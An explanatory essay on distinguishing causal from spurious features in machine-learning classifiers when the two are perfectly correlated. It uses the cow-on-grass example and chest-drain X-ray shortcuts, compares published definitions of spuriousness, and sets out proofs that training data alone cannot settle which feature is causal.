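# Telling a spurious feature from a causal one when the two are perfectly correlated

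## The problem and the terms needed to state it

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs into cows and camels or X-rays into healthy and diseased. In machine learning, a training procedure searches for a sorting rule that gives the right answers on a collection of examples, and people then apply that rule to new inputs. Often several different rules give the right answers on the examples. If every cow in the collection stands on grass and every camel on sand, a rule based on the animal gets every picture right, and so does a rule based on the ground. The two rules give different answers only on pictures such as a cow on sand, and the collection has none.

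The example of the cow on the beach goes back to *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which printed the labels that Clarifai, a commercial image-recognition service, gave to three photographs of cows. The service returned "cow" with 0.99 confidence for cows in an alpine pasture. Its top five labels for one beach scene included water and seashore but no animal, and its labels for another included "mammal" but not "cow". *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) turned this into the field's standard thought experiment, in which a network learns to call green landscapes cows and beige landscapes camels. In that version *most* cows stand on grass, so a few exceptions remain in the data. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) removed the exceptions, so a rule based on the animal and a rule based on the background both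 score perfectly, and nothing in the training data favours either.

A medical example has higher stakes. A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, caused by air leaking into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a drain, a thin tube that is visible on the X-ray. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. The team then found that the network's AUC was 0.94 for pneumothorax with a drain and 0.77 without. AUC is the probability that the network ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Patients without a drain are untreated and can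 die of the condition, so the network did worse on the patients for whom detection would be most useful.

Newer models still have this problem. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) evaluates six models that learn from X-rays paired with written reports. Five did better on images with drains, and the sixth was close to chance even on an ordinary test. The gap can be small for one of the six, MedCLIP. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on top of MedCLIP's image network had an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without.

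### The two-by-two table

A *label* is the right answer attached to an example ("cow", "pneumothorax"). A *feature* is any property of the input that a rule could use, such as the shape of the animal, the colour of the ground or the presence of a tube. The *causal feature*, written C, is the property that the label really depends on. The *spurious feature*, or *shortcut*, written S, predicts the label in training but need not do so elsewhere. (Researchers disagree about what exactly makes a feature spurious, but the cow and the grass are clear enough to begin with.)

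The *training distribution* is the source of the training examples, defined by which inputs it can produce and how often. A photographer who visits only pastures and deserts is one such source. *Distribution shift* means that the inputs a classifier receives in use come from a different source. Beery and colleagues measured its effect on accuracy with automatic wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. Their network, trained on pictures from ten camera sites, misclassified 19% of new animal pictures from those sites and 41% of pictures from other sites, although the species and the region were the same. Lighting and equipment changed along with the scenery, so the figures give a rough size for the effect of the shift but don't isolate the effect of the background.

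A shift does not necessarily make a rule fail. In *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, Li (2026) distinguishes three facts: S correlates with the label in training, the trained rule uses S, and the rule fails in use. Every cow in training can appear on grass without the rule relying on grass, and a rule that does rely on it keeps working as long as cows still appear on grass.

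With two values for each feature there are four kinds of input.

| | **S: grass** | **S: sand** |
|---|---|---|
| **C: cow** | In training, labelled "cow" | *Conflict case: no examples* |
| **C: camel** | *Conflict case: no examples* | In training, labelled "camel" |

Training fills the two cells on the diagonal. The other two are empty and correspond to the *conflict cases*, the inputs on which C and S disagree. A *candidate rule* is any labelling rule that fits all the training data, so it must label the filled cells correctly but can give either answer in each empty cell. This leaves four candidate rules: go by the animal, go by the ground, answer "cow" if there is a cow or grass, and answer "cow" only if there is a cow and grass. Most discussions mention only the first two, but the others matter when someone starts adding examples. A single labelled cow on sand is enough to choose between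 the animal and ground rules, as Lee and colleagues note, but the "cow or grass" rule also fits that example. Ruling it out takes a labelled camel on grass.

*Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) assigns a probability to each cell. Let *s* be the share of cows and *p* the probability that an animal stands on its usual ground. Cows on grass have probability *ps* and camels on sand have probability *p*(1 − *s*). The conflict cells, cows on sand and camels on grass, have probabilities (1 − *p*)*s* and (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*). With *s* = 0.5, each conflict cell holds 2.5% of the pictures when *p* = 0.95 and none when *p* = 1.

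The same grid works for text. A 2026 write-up from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, describes a language model trained to separate code with Spanish text from English prose. When the researchers tested it on the two missing cells, Spanish prose and English code, the model sorted them by language.

The chest drains, by contrast, fill all four cells. In Pedersen and colleagues' test images, 1,692 pneumothorax cases had a drain and 973 did not. Among the images without pneumothorax, 10,494 had a drain and 12,437 did not. These counts are rough, because a network assigned the drain labels for the images without pneumothorax, and it had missed a drain in three of the five images that the team inspected. The radiologist in the 2019 study also found drains in a larger share of the pneumothorax cases, 80% against 63% here. With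 either share, the correlation is far from perfect. It would be perfect if, for example, a hospital X-rayed its pneumothorax patients only after inserting the drain and never X-rayed a patient who had a drain for another reason.

### An empty cell in the sample or in the distribution

A cell can be empty for two reasons, which call for different remedies. The source may produce images of cows on sand so rarely that none appeared in the sample. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists this sort of sampling noise among the origins of spurious correlations. Or the source may be unable to produce images of cows on sand at all, because no one took pictures on a beach.

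Suppose conflict cases make up 1% of what the source produces. A sample of 100 pictures then has a 37% chance (0.99 to the power 100) of containing none. For 1,000 pictures, the chance is about one in 23,000. So when the gap is an accident of sampling, more data of the same kind will close it fairly quickly. If the rate is exactly zero, even a million pictures will contain no conflict cases. *Perfect correlation* has this stricter meaning, that C and S agree on every input the training distribution can produce. *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (2026), which concerns shortcuts in the reasoning of language models, formalizes the point with a bound that depends on how much of the relevant variety the data cover, not on the number of examples. More data from a homogeneous source may therefore fail to correct a shortcut.

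Someone with only the sample cannot be sure which situation applies. If ten thousand pictures include no conflict cases, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the conflict rate is below about 0.03%, but not that it is zero.

Testing the classifier on data set aside at random does not help either. The held-out data comes from the same distribution and has the same two empty cells, so the animal rule and the ground rule both score perfectly. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) named the general problem. A training procedure is *underspecified* if it could return many different predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Which predictor it returns may then depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed that sets the network's starting values, and the choice becomes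 visible only when the inputs change.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from what they call structural failure, where the most accurate predictor on the training distribution must use the shortcut. Their example of structural failure is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around the lesions they thought cancerous, possibly using information that was not in the photograph, so ignoring the ink would have reduced accuracy. In the cow and camel data, ignoring the shortcut would not reduce accuracy, because the animal rule is already perfect there, but the data contain no evidence that would single out that rule. They describe this as a lack of *positivity*, the statistical requirement that every relevant combination of values has some chance of occurring, which would mean a table with no empty cells.

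### Identifiability

How much can unlimited data settle? A little algebra helps. Write C = +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, S = +1 for grass and −1 for sand, and let the label be +1 for "cow" and −1 for "camel". Consider rules that compute a score

*a*·C + *b*·S

and suppose the score has to equal the label. A cow on grass gives the equation *a* + *b* = 1. A camel on sand gives −*a* − *b* = −1, which is the same equation again. Every further picture from the training distribution repeats one of the two. The weights (1, 0), which use only the animal, satisfy it. So do (0, 1), which use only the ground, and (½, ½), and for that matter (3, −2).

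A quantity is *identifiable* if the data distribution and the stated assumptions determine its value. Here *a* + *b* is identifiable, but *a* alone is not. One example of a cow on sand, labelled "cow", would add the equation *a* − *b* = 1, leaving *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 as the only solution.

The assumptions are part of the definition, and some rule out much more than others. Assuming that *b* = 0 solves the problem, but only because it specifies in advance which feature is the shortcut. The assumption that exactly one of the two weights is zero is also true, but it leaves both the animal rule and the ground rule possible.

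There is still a fact about which feature is causal, and in this case the label depended on the animal all along. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the general point that identifiability concerns what someone can reliably recover, not what exists.

### Representing apart and selecting

Learning a rule from the training data that uses C alone involves two steps. *Representing apart* means encoding C and S as two distinct features, without yet knowing which is causal. *Selecting* means determining which one is causal and predicting from it alone.

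Lee and colleagues first learn to represent the two features separately, then select between them. They train one network with two output branches. Both branches have to fit the training labels, and a penalty pushes their predictions towards statistical independence on a second, unlabelled set of images, drawn from the distribution where the classifier will be used. In the cow and camel case, one branch can become an animal classifier and the other a background classifier, but this stage doesn't identify which is which. To select a branch, Lee and colleagues obtain true labels for a few images on which the branches disagree most, or have a person check which part of the picture each branch responds to. They acknowledge that selection requires information that the first stage did not use.

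Other methods start with selection. Deep Feature Reweighting refits only the last layer of a trained network, using data in which someone has marked the shortcut. It works only if the network already represents both features, and *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) notes that this is a substantial assumption without much theory behind it. The Redwood experiments separate selection from representation in a different way. Naming the intended feature in the prompt during training usually moved the model's answers towards that feature but barely changed its internal representation of the passage.

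The distinction matters because a good final score can hide which step selected the feature. Lee and colleagues observe that earlier methods tuned their settings on labelled data from the target distribution. If those data contain conflict cases, the feature can be selected during tuning, and the method gets credit for a result that came from a few extra labels.

### The question and the answers on offer

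The problem is whether a learner given only the two filled cells can come to predict from C alone and, if not, what must be added. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) argue in *ZIN* that learning the stable features from undivided data is impossible without further inductive biases or additional information. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, makes the same claim about shortcuts in general and gives a short proof. Most of the disagreement is therefore about what to add.

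The most direct addition is a labelled conflict case, such as a photograph of the cow on the beach with the label "cow". A set of unlabelled conflict cases, as in the two-branch network, takes less work to collect. Arjovsky and colleagues propose using several *environments*, which are labelled subsets of the data collected under different conditions, such as one country where 80% of the cows stand on grass and another where 90% do. The aim is to keep the features that predict the label in the same way in both. This requires the environments to differ enough, and *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) shows that with too little diversity, recovering those features is statistically impossible.

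Experiments are another way to tell the features apart. Alavi studies edited inputs, in which a program replaces the background but keeps the animal and the label. A person can also tell the learner which feature matters, in words or by marking it. In *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* (2021), a detector trained on fewer images, but with marks showing where the lung lining had come away, relied much less on the tubes.

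The remaining answer adds no data. Every learning method has an *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes it select one candidate rule over another that fits equally well. In the algebra above, a bias towards small weights (the least *a*² + *b*²) selects the unique rule (½, ½), but that rule scores a cow on sand at exactly zero. Some other bias might favour C. People disagree about whether that would count as learning the difference from the data or as *prior knowledge*, which is an input beyond the training examples that treats C and S differently.

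## What makes one feature causal and the other spurious

Treating C and S differently requires an account of what makes the animal causal and the grass spurious. Nearly everyone classifies them this way in the cow example, but published definitions use different criteria, and a few no longer give this classification when the correlation is perfect.

### Definitions that need only the data

The simplest definition relies on counting how often features and labels occur together. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that in language-understanding tasks every correlation between a single feature and the label is spurious. For yes/no features *x*ᵢ and a yes/no label *y*, their ideal dataset has *p*(*y* | *x*ᵢ) = 0.5 for every *i*, so only combinations of features can predict the label. Their example is the word "amazing" in film reviews. It usually accompanies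 praise, but it also appears in sarcasm and after negations, so a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone.

In the cow pictures, this test classifies both grass and the cow's shape as spurious, because every picture with either one has the label "cow". If all four cells of the table had equal numbers of pictures, grass would become uninformative and the animal's shape would be the only "spurious" feature left. Gardner and colleagues limit their claim to language, where it is plausible that no single word settles the meaning, so the cow example doesn't refute them, but it does show that their definition doesn't work for images. *UNMASK* (2026) still defines a spurious correlation in text this way, as any attribute A with P(Y | A) ≠ P(Y), but uses the definition only to collect candidates and then tests which of them the trained model relies on.

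Gardner and colleagues also model how such correlations arise. A collector starts from balanced data and, whenever the feature appears with the "wrong" label, discards the example with probability *r* and draws again. The share of examples with the feature that carry the "right" label is then 1/(2 − *r*), which is 0.5 for *r* = 0 and about 0.67 for *r* = 0.5. It reaches 1 for *r* = 1, as when a photographer throws away every picture of a camel on grass.

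*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives another data-based definition, in which a feature is spurious if it carries information about the label that the core feature lacks in training, but carries no such information in deployment. This definition fits the surgical ink in the skin-cancer photographs well, but not the grass. Anyone who knows that the animal is a cow already knows the label, so under perfect correlation the grass adds no information in training and doesn't count as spurious.

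### Parents of the label

A *causal model* is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and the *parents* of a variable are its direct causes. On this approach, a spurious feature predicts the label but is not one of its parents. *Linking a predictive model to causal effect estimation* (2023) lists the features that can predict a label: its causes, its effects, and other effects of its causes. It argues that a model built on the parents is more robust than one built on all the predictive features.

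In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, a variable X₁ causes Y, with added noise of variance σ², and Y causes X₂, with added noise of variance 1. The best linear prediction of Y from both variables gives X₁ a weight of 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂ a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1). With σ² = 10, the effect, X₂, gets a weight of 10/11 and the cause, X₁, gets 1/11. These weights change whenever σ² changes, whereas the best linear prediction from X₁ alone always gives it a weight of 1.

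Whether the cow's shape is a causal parent of the label depends on what the label records. If an annotator looks at the photograph and types "cow", the pixels cause the label, so the shape is a parent and the grass isn't, provided that the annotator ignores the grass. But if the label records which species stood in front of the camera, the cow caused the cow-shaped pixels, so the shape is an effect of the label and counts as spurious. Arjovsky and colleagues present this dispute as a dialogue between two students, and *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) describes both positions without settling it.

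The chest X-rays are a harder case for this definition. A collapsed lung produces a visible edge on the image, and it also leads a doctor to insert a drain. If the label records the disease, both features are effects of the label and neither is a parent. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which studies text classifiers, calls shortcuts that arise the way the drain did *label-generated* features. That term also describes the lung edge, so it doesn't distinguish the two features.

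### Altering one feature and keeping the rest

The most intuitive test is to put the cow on a beach and ask whether it is still a cow. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turn this into a requirement on classifiers. Let Z be something that should not affect the answer, and let X(*z*) be the input that would have occurred if Z had been *z* and everything else had stayed the same. A classifier *f* is *counterfactually invariant* to Z if

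*f*(X(*z*)) = *f*(X(*z*′)) for all *z* and *z*′.

If Z is the ground, the animal rule passes and the ground rule fails; if Z is the animal, the results are reversed. So the definition doesn't identify the spurious feature, and someone has to name it first. Veitch and colleagues accept this and leave it to the analyst to judge which dependencies are spurious in a particular problem. Applying the same test to the true label instead of the classifier's output does give a definition, in which a feature is spurious if it predicts the label but changing the feature doesn't change the label. This is closest to what C and S mean in the cow example.

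Nobody can see the same scene both ways, so Veitch and colleagues also derive conditions that researchers can check on ordinary data. If the label causes the input, an invariant classifier's output must be independent of Z among inputs with the same label. If the input causes the label, and Z and the label share a cause, the output must be independent of Z altogether. Perfect correlation makes both conditions useless. All the cows stand on grass, so the ground never varies among cows and every rule passes the first condition. The second condition excludes every accurate rule, including the animal rule, because the ground and the label always match in these pictures.

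Wang and Jordan, in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, work with two probabilities that the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined. Write Y(Z = *z*) for the label an input would have had if its feature Z had been *z*. Then

- probability of sufficiency: PS = P( Y(Z = *z*) = *y* | Z ≠ *z*, Y ≠ *y* )
- probability of necessity: PN = P( Y(Z ≠ *z*) ≠ *y* | Z = *z*, Y = *y* )

The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that adding the feature produces the label where both were absent. The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that removing the feature removes the label where both were present. Both are 0 for grass, because adding grass under a camel doesn't make it a cow, and removing the grass from under a cow doesn't stop it being one. Both are 1 for the cow's shape. Wang and Jordan call a feature non-spurious to the degree that its PS is high.

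These verdicts are right, but they depend on inputs that the training data lack. PS for grass involves changing a camel on sand to a camel on grass, and PN involves changing a cow on grass to a cow on sand. In the two-by-two table, changing one feature of a picture in a filled cell always leads to an empty cell.

### The horizontal bar and the vertical bar

Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, built an artificial case in which the answer is known. Two hidden coins control what appears in an image. The first adds a vertical bar and the second adds a horizontal bar. A behaviour T, such as whether a neuron fires, becomes more likely if the image has a horizontal bar, and also if the first coin came up "on". The vertical bar predicts T as well as the horizontal one because it shows how the first coin landed. Drawing a horizontal bar into an image by hand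 affects T, but drawing a vertical bar does not, because it leaves the coin unchanged.

They generalize this by sorting images in two ways. Two images belong to the same *observational class* if T is equally probable when either is seen, P(T | image). They belong to the same *causal class* if T is equally probable when either is produced by intervention, P(T | man(image)). The bars give four observational classes (neither bar, only the horizontal, only the vertical, or both) but only two causal classes, with and without a horizontal bar. The *visual cause* is whatever determines an image's causal class. The *spurious correlate* is whatever distinguishes observational classes within one causal class, which here is the vertical bar.

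Images with a single bar occur in this set-up only because the two coins are independent. If one coin controlled both bars, the data would contain two observational classes, images with both bars and images with neither, and no one could tell from the data which bar was causal. To find out, someone would have to draw images with a single bar and see what happened.

### Eisenstein's case for domain knowledge

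Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, shows with a toy grammar that being informative and affecting the label are independent properties. The grammar produces restaurant reviews. Favourable reviews of pizza and unfavourable reviews of sushi each have probability (1 + α)/4, and the two opposite combinations each have (1 − α)/4. Unless α is zero, the word "pizza" predicts a favourable review, although swapping it for "sushi" would not change what the reviewer thought of the meal. (At α = 1 the two opposite combinations vanish, which reproduces the cow and camel table.)

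A word can also affect the verdict without being correlated with it. Suppose the phrases "was delicious", "wasn't disappointing", "was disappointing" and "wasn't delicious" are equally common. The first two are favourable and the last two unfavourable. Each word appears equally often on both sides, so no word is informative by itself, but swapping "was" with "wasn't", or "delicious" with "disappointing", reverses the verdict.

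A word passes Gardner's test only when the data are balanced in every respect, and a larger grammar requires more kinds of balance. In practice nearly every word fails, and deciding which failures threaten a classifier takes knowledge of the subject. For example, reviewers who dislike pizza are easier to imagine than reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult. More generally, Eisenstein expects frequencies to change more readily between settings than the meanings of words do. By the same reasoning, photographers' habits change more readily than the shape of cows. Eisenstein concludes that spuriousness can't be meaningfully defined without knowledge of the subject. Each definition above either gives the wrong answer about the cow or needs a fact that is missing from the two filled cells, though the toy model doesn't prove Eisenstein's conclusion for every conceivable definition.

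### Facts about the world and facts about intention

The missing fact that would tell the causal feature from the spurious one can be of two sorts. One sort is a fact about the world. Suppose every patient who recovered took a new drug, and the drug always came in a blue box. A trial that puts the drug in white boxes and sugar pills in blue ones will show whether the drug or the packaging cured them, regardless of what the researchers hoped to find.

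Suppose a folder holds pictures of cows on grass, marked 1, and camels on sand, marked 0. Either a farmer who wants to count livestock or a surveyor who wants to map pasture could have made this folder. Whether 1 should mean "cow" or "pasture" depends on what the person who wants the classifier intends, so no experiment on cows, grass or cameras can reveal it. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2026) say the correlation in the cow example is spurious because the developer meant the model to learn something else, even though cows may well be found mostly on grass in the real world too.

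When annotators supply the labels, the distinction between labels set by the designer's intent and labels set by fact is slightly less clear. A researcher can show annotators a cow on a beach and record what they type, which is an experiment with a definite result. Chalupka and colleagues regard standard image collections as causal data already, because people assigned the labels in response to the images. But such an experiment shows how the annotators understood their instructions, and the designer may reply that they misunderstood, whereas nobody can overrule a biopsy result that way.

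Often both the causal facts and the intended meaning of the label matter. A chest drain follows a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) and doesn't cause it. But someone has to choose whether the label should mean "pneumothorax" or "untreated pneumothorax", and under the second meaning a drain is legitimate evidence against the label.

In practice, researchers rarely define spurious correlations in causal terms. Bell and Wang surveyed 287 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations and shortcuts and found that only 12 (4%) used a causal definition. The others called a correlation spurious because it failed to generalize to new data (44%), was irrelevant to the task (36%), was harmful (28%) or was not one a human would use (18%). Some papers gave several reasons.

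These uses of "spurious" don't always cover the same correlations. The moon's phase drives both the tides and the brightness of the night, so brightness predicts the tide without causing it, and this correlation generalizes. Online abuse disproportionately targets minority groups, so mentions of those groups also predict abuse reliably on new data, but a filter that relies on them does harm by deleting innocent posts. "Fails to generalize" is also incomplete unless the new data is specified, since any correlation breaks down under some distribution.

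### Negation, where the shortcut is part of the answer

In *natural language inference*, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Crowdworkers who had to write contradictions often just negated the first sentence, so "not" became a strong predictor of contradiction. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, point out that "not", unlike the usual shortcuts, can change the correct answer. If the first sentence describes a sum compounding over time and the second says it will not grow, the two contradict each other, but removing "not" removes the contradiction. A model therefore needs to take the word into account, but it would make mistakes if it answered "contradiction" whenever the word appeared.

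In their terms "not" has a high PN and a low PS, while for a film's title in a review both probabilities are zero. They define spuriousness as 1 − PS, and admit that this may be too strict for language, where context can modify the effect of almost any word. The definitions split over it:

| A feature is spurious if it predicts the label and … | Grass | Cow's shape | "Not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| it does so on its own | Yes | Yes | Yes |
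| it is not a parent of the annotator's label | Yes | No | No |
| altering it leaves the label unchanged | Yes | No | No |
| its probability of sufficiency is low | Yes | No | Yes |

Suppose "not" appeared in every contradiction in the training data and nowhere else. The causal feature C would be the clash between the two sentences, and the spurious feature S would be the presence of "not". The conflict cases would be contradictions without a "not" and pairs that contain "not" but don't contradict each other. But "not" is often part of what makes two sentences clash, so a learner can't learn C by discarding S.

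Joshi and colleagues tested this with a feature of the same type, the share of words in the second sentence that also occur in the first. They fine-tuned a language model, RoBERTa-large, on data in which the feature no longer correlated with the label, then gradually erased the feature from the model's internal representation. Accuracy fell sharply on the pairs that the erasure affected most, such as those with high overlap in which the first sentence does not imply the second. Erasing an irrelevant feature, a pair of exclamation marks they had added to the text, had little effect on accuracy.

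Measuring reliance on such a feature is also difficult, because a tester has to keep the overlap high while changing something else. On pairs with high overlap and no implication, the same type of model, trained on ordinary data, scored 56.2% on HANS, a test built for this purpose, and 93.6% on examples from the standard collection. HANS uses constructions that are rare in the training data, such as the passive voice, so some of the model's failures may come from unfamiliar grammar rather than the shortcut.

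## The argument that training data alone cannot decide

People largely agree on which property is the shortcut in the cow and grass example, unlike in the example of the word "not". But a short proof shows that no method can guarantee finding the shortcut from only the two filled cells of the table.

### Two worlds with the same training data

In two hypothetical worlds, a photographer visits the same pastures and deserts and takes the same pictures. The correct label depends on the animal (C) in World 1 and on the ground (S) in World 2.

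1. Every training picture shows either a cow on grass, with the label "cow" in both worlds, or a camel on sand, with the label "camel" in both. The two training distributions are therefore identical.
2. A learning method turns training data into a classifier. Identical data lead to the same classifier or, if the method uses random numbers, to the same classifiers with the same probabilities.
3. The conflict cases are the same two pictures in both worlds, but with opposite labels. A cow on sand is a "cow" in World 1 and a "camel" in World 2. A camel on grass is a "camel" in World 1 and a "cow" in World 2.
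4. Whichever answer the classifier gives for one of these pictures, it is right in exactly one world. So if both worlds test it on the same mix of conflict cases, its two accuracies add up to 1.

Alavi proves this as a proposition and calls it folklore. The animal rule scores 100% on the conflict cases in World 1 and 0% in World 2, and the ground rule does the reverse. If a test uses the two pictures equally often, the "cow or grass" rule scores 50% in each world, as does tossing a coin. A method that returns the animal rule for nine random seeds out of ten, and the ground rule for the tenth, averages 90% in World 1 and 10% in World 2. One of the two accuracies is always 50% or less. (With more than two labels the sum can fall below 1, since a classifier that calls the cow on sand a "horse" is wrong in both worlds.)

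A learner could still succeed on real cows without contradicting the proof. A network that always learned the animal rule would be right every time in World 1, the world we care about. But it would be wrong every time in World 2, so its success in World 1 must come from something other than the training data.

Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, extend the argument to any two models that fit the same data. Suppose the two models disagree on a share *d* of the new inputs that matter. Whenever they disagree, a learner's answer must differ from at least one of them, so its two error rates add up to at least *d*. In one of the two worlds, then,

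expected error ≥ *d*/2.

This bound depends only on which cells of the table are filled, so more data of the same kind can't lower it.

They tested this with images of three handwritten digits. The first digit is a pointer that selects the left of the other two digits if it is small (0 to 4) and the right one if it is large (5 to 9). The label records whether the selected digit is large. In training, large digits are coloured close to red and small ones close to green. Each training image therefore has the same label in a "shape world", where the label depends on the digits themselves, as in a "hue world", where it depends on their colours.

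Networks trained on up to 60,000 of these images made no errors on held-out images. The researchers then edited one digit at a time by recolouring it or swapping it for a digit of the other size. The hue world and the shape world differ on 26% of these edits, and the networks differed from the shape world at the same rate. Khanzadeh and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned the hue world. By the bound above, any method trained on these images must be wrong on at least 13% of the edits in one of the two worlds. When one digit in ten had a random colour, so that the data included conflict cases, the error fell to 3% as the training set grew.

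Having several models that fit the data isn't always a problem. *Causality and Generalizability* (2021) counts generalization as possible if a single function has the lowest worst-case error under every model that fits. The cow and camel data fail this condition because the only rule that avoids all errors is the animal rule in World 1 and the ground rule in World 2.

### Prior odds and symmetry

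The same argument has a Bayesian form. Bayes' rule says how someone who is unsure which world they are in should respond to data:

P(World 1 | data) / P(World 2 | data) = [P(World 1) / P(World 2)] × [P(data | World 1) / P(data | World 2)]

The last factor is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how much better one world predicts the data than the other. Here it is 1, because each possible training set has the same probability in both worlds. Someone who starts out thinking World 1 is nine times as likely as World 2 will still think so after seeing any number of pictures.

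If labels are always right, a single conflict case, such as a cow on sand labeled "cow", rules out World 2. If annotators get 5% of labels wrong, the likelihood ratio for that picture is 0.95/0.05 = 19, so even odds become 19 to 1. Label errors on ordinary training pictures don't help tell the worlds apart, since they are equally likely in both.

The calculation assumes that both worlds make the same pictures equally likely, which may not hold. A surveyor mapping pasture would presumably have photographed some empty fields, so a folder with an animal in every picture raises the odds that a farmer made it. This inference is sensible, but it relies on prior knowledge of how farmers and surveyors behave, and that knowledge treats the animal and the ground differently.

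A learner that treats C and S alike must return a rule that stays the same when C and S are swapped. Each picture can be written as a pair of numbers, with the animal (C) first and the ground (S) second, so a cow on grass is (+1, +1) and a camel on sand is (−1, −1). Treating C and S alike means that if someone swapped the two columns of the data, the learner would return the same rule with C and S swapped. But swapping the columns changes none of the training examples, so the learner must return its original rule, which means the original and swapped rules are the same.

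The animal rule fails this test because the swap turns it into the ground rule. A learner that always returns the same rule must return either "cow or grass" or "cow and grass", and each gets one conflict case right and the other wrong. A learner that uses random numbers can return the animal rule, but it must return the ground rule equally often. Both kinds of learner average 50% on the conflict cases in both worlds, whereas the two-worlds proof also allowed 100% in one world and 0% in the other. The smallest-weights rule (½, ½) is a borderline instance.

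Real image networks receive pixels, not two columns, and detecting an animal's outline takes different computations from detecting a green background, so there is no reason to expect a network to treat the two features symmetrically. The symmetry argument shows only that any tendency to choose C must come from a difference in how the learner handles the two features.

### How many rules remain

Two worlds are enough for the proof, but they understate how much the data leave open. With two features there are two empty cells, hence 2² = 4 candidate rules. Now suppose the sky is always blue over the pastures and white over the desert. Three features make eight kinds of picture, of which training still contains only two, so the other six are free and there are 2⁶ = 64 candidate rules. With *k* yes/no features, all perfectly correlated, the number is

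2^(2^*k* − 2).

The number of models that fit the training data is 16,384 for four features and more than a billion for five. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove a general version for a class of causal models, in which the number of models that fit is 2 to the power of the number of empty cells, and all of them have the same likelihood.

Only three of the 64 rules for animal, ground and sky depend on a single feature. Assuming that just one feature matters therefore removes 61 rules without favouring any feature. Two well-chosen labelled conflict cases are then always enough to find the right rule, whereas without the assumption it would take all six. The two labels are still needed because the three remaining rules fit the original data equally well.

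### The argument without perfect correlation

Empty cells are not necessary for an impossibility result. Lin and colleagues prove one for data in which every combination occurs. They want to find the direct causes of the label, which they call *invariant features*, in data that mix several environments without recording which example came from which. Their example has two yes/no features, X₁ and X₂, and a yes/no label Y:

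| | **X₂ matches Y** | **X₂ differs from Y** |
|---|---|---|
| **X₁ matches Y** | 0.6375 | 0.1125 |
| **X₁ differs from Y** | 0.2125 | 0.0375 |

Two different processes produce these probabilities, each with two environments that supply half the data each.

- In process A, X₁ is a fair coin toss and Y copies it with probability 0.75. X₂ then copies Y, with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.9 in the other, which averages 0.85. The cause of the label is X₁.
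- In process B, X₂ is a fair coin toss and Y copies it with probability 0.85. X₁ then copies Y, with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.7 in the other, which averages 0.75. The cause of the label is X₂.

In the mixed data from either process, X₁ matches the label with probability 0.75 and X₂ independently matches it with probability 0.85. Multiplying gives the probabilities in the table: 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375, 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.1125, 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.2125 and 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375. No amount of mixed data can show which process produced it, but someone who knew which environment each example came from could look for the feature whose match rate stays constant across environments.

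Their Theorem 1 generalizes the example. Take any mixed data with invariant features X_v and spurious features X_s, where the spurious features are related to the label. There is then a different set of invariant features, including at least some of X_s, that together with suitable noise generates exactly the same distribution of inputs and labels. In the simplest case the proof just writes the joint probability in another order:

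P(X_v, X_s, Y) = P(X_s) × P(Y | X_s) × P(X_v | X_s, Y)

This can serve as a recipe for generating the data by drawing the shortcut first, then the label given the shortcut, and finally the feature that was really the cause. So there is always a causal story in which the shortcut produced the label. The theorem doesn't require that story to be plausible, and a learner that could recognize implausible stories might reject it. Lin and colleagues accept this and ask researchers to state such inductive biases openly.

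They also show what happens when a method relies on a bias without stating it. They used two datasets of handwritten 0s and 1s in red or green ink. In CMNIST, a standard test, the digit's shape is the cause of the label and colour is the shortcut, as in process A. They built the second dataset, MCOLOR, by swapping these roles, so colour is the cause and shape is the shortcut, as in process B. The two training sets have the same joint distribution of shape, colour and label. In the test sets, the shortcut matches the label only 10% of the time.

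| | **Knows the environments?** | **CMNIST test accuracy** | **MCOLOR test accuracy** |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape alone (calculated) | – | 75% | 10% |
| Colour alone (calculated) | – | 10% | 85% |
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimization | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

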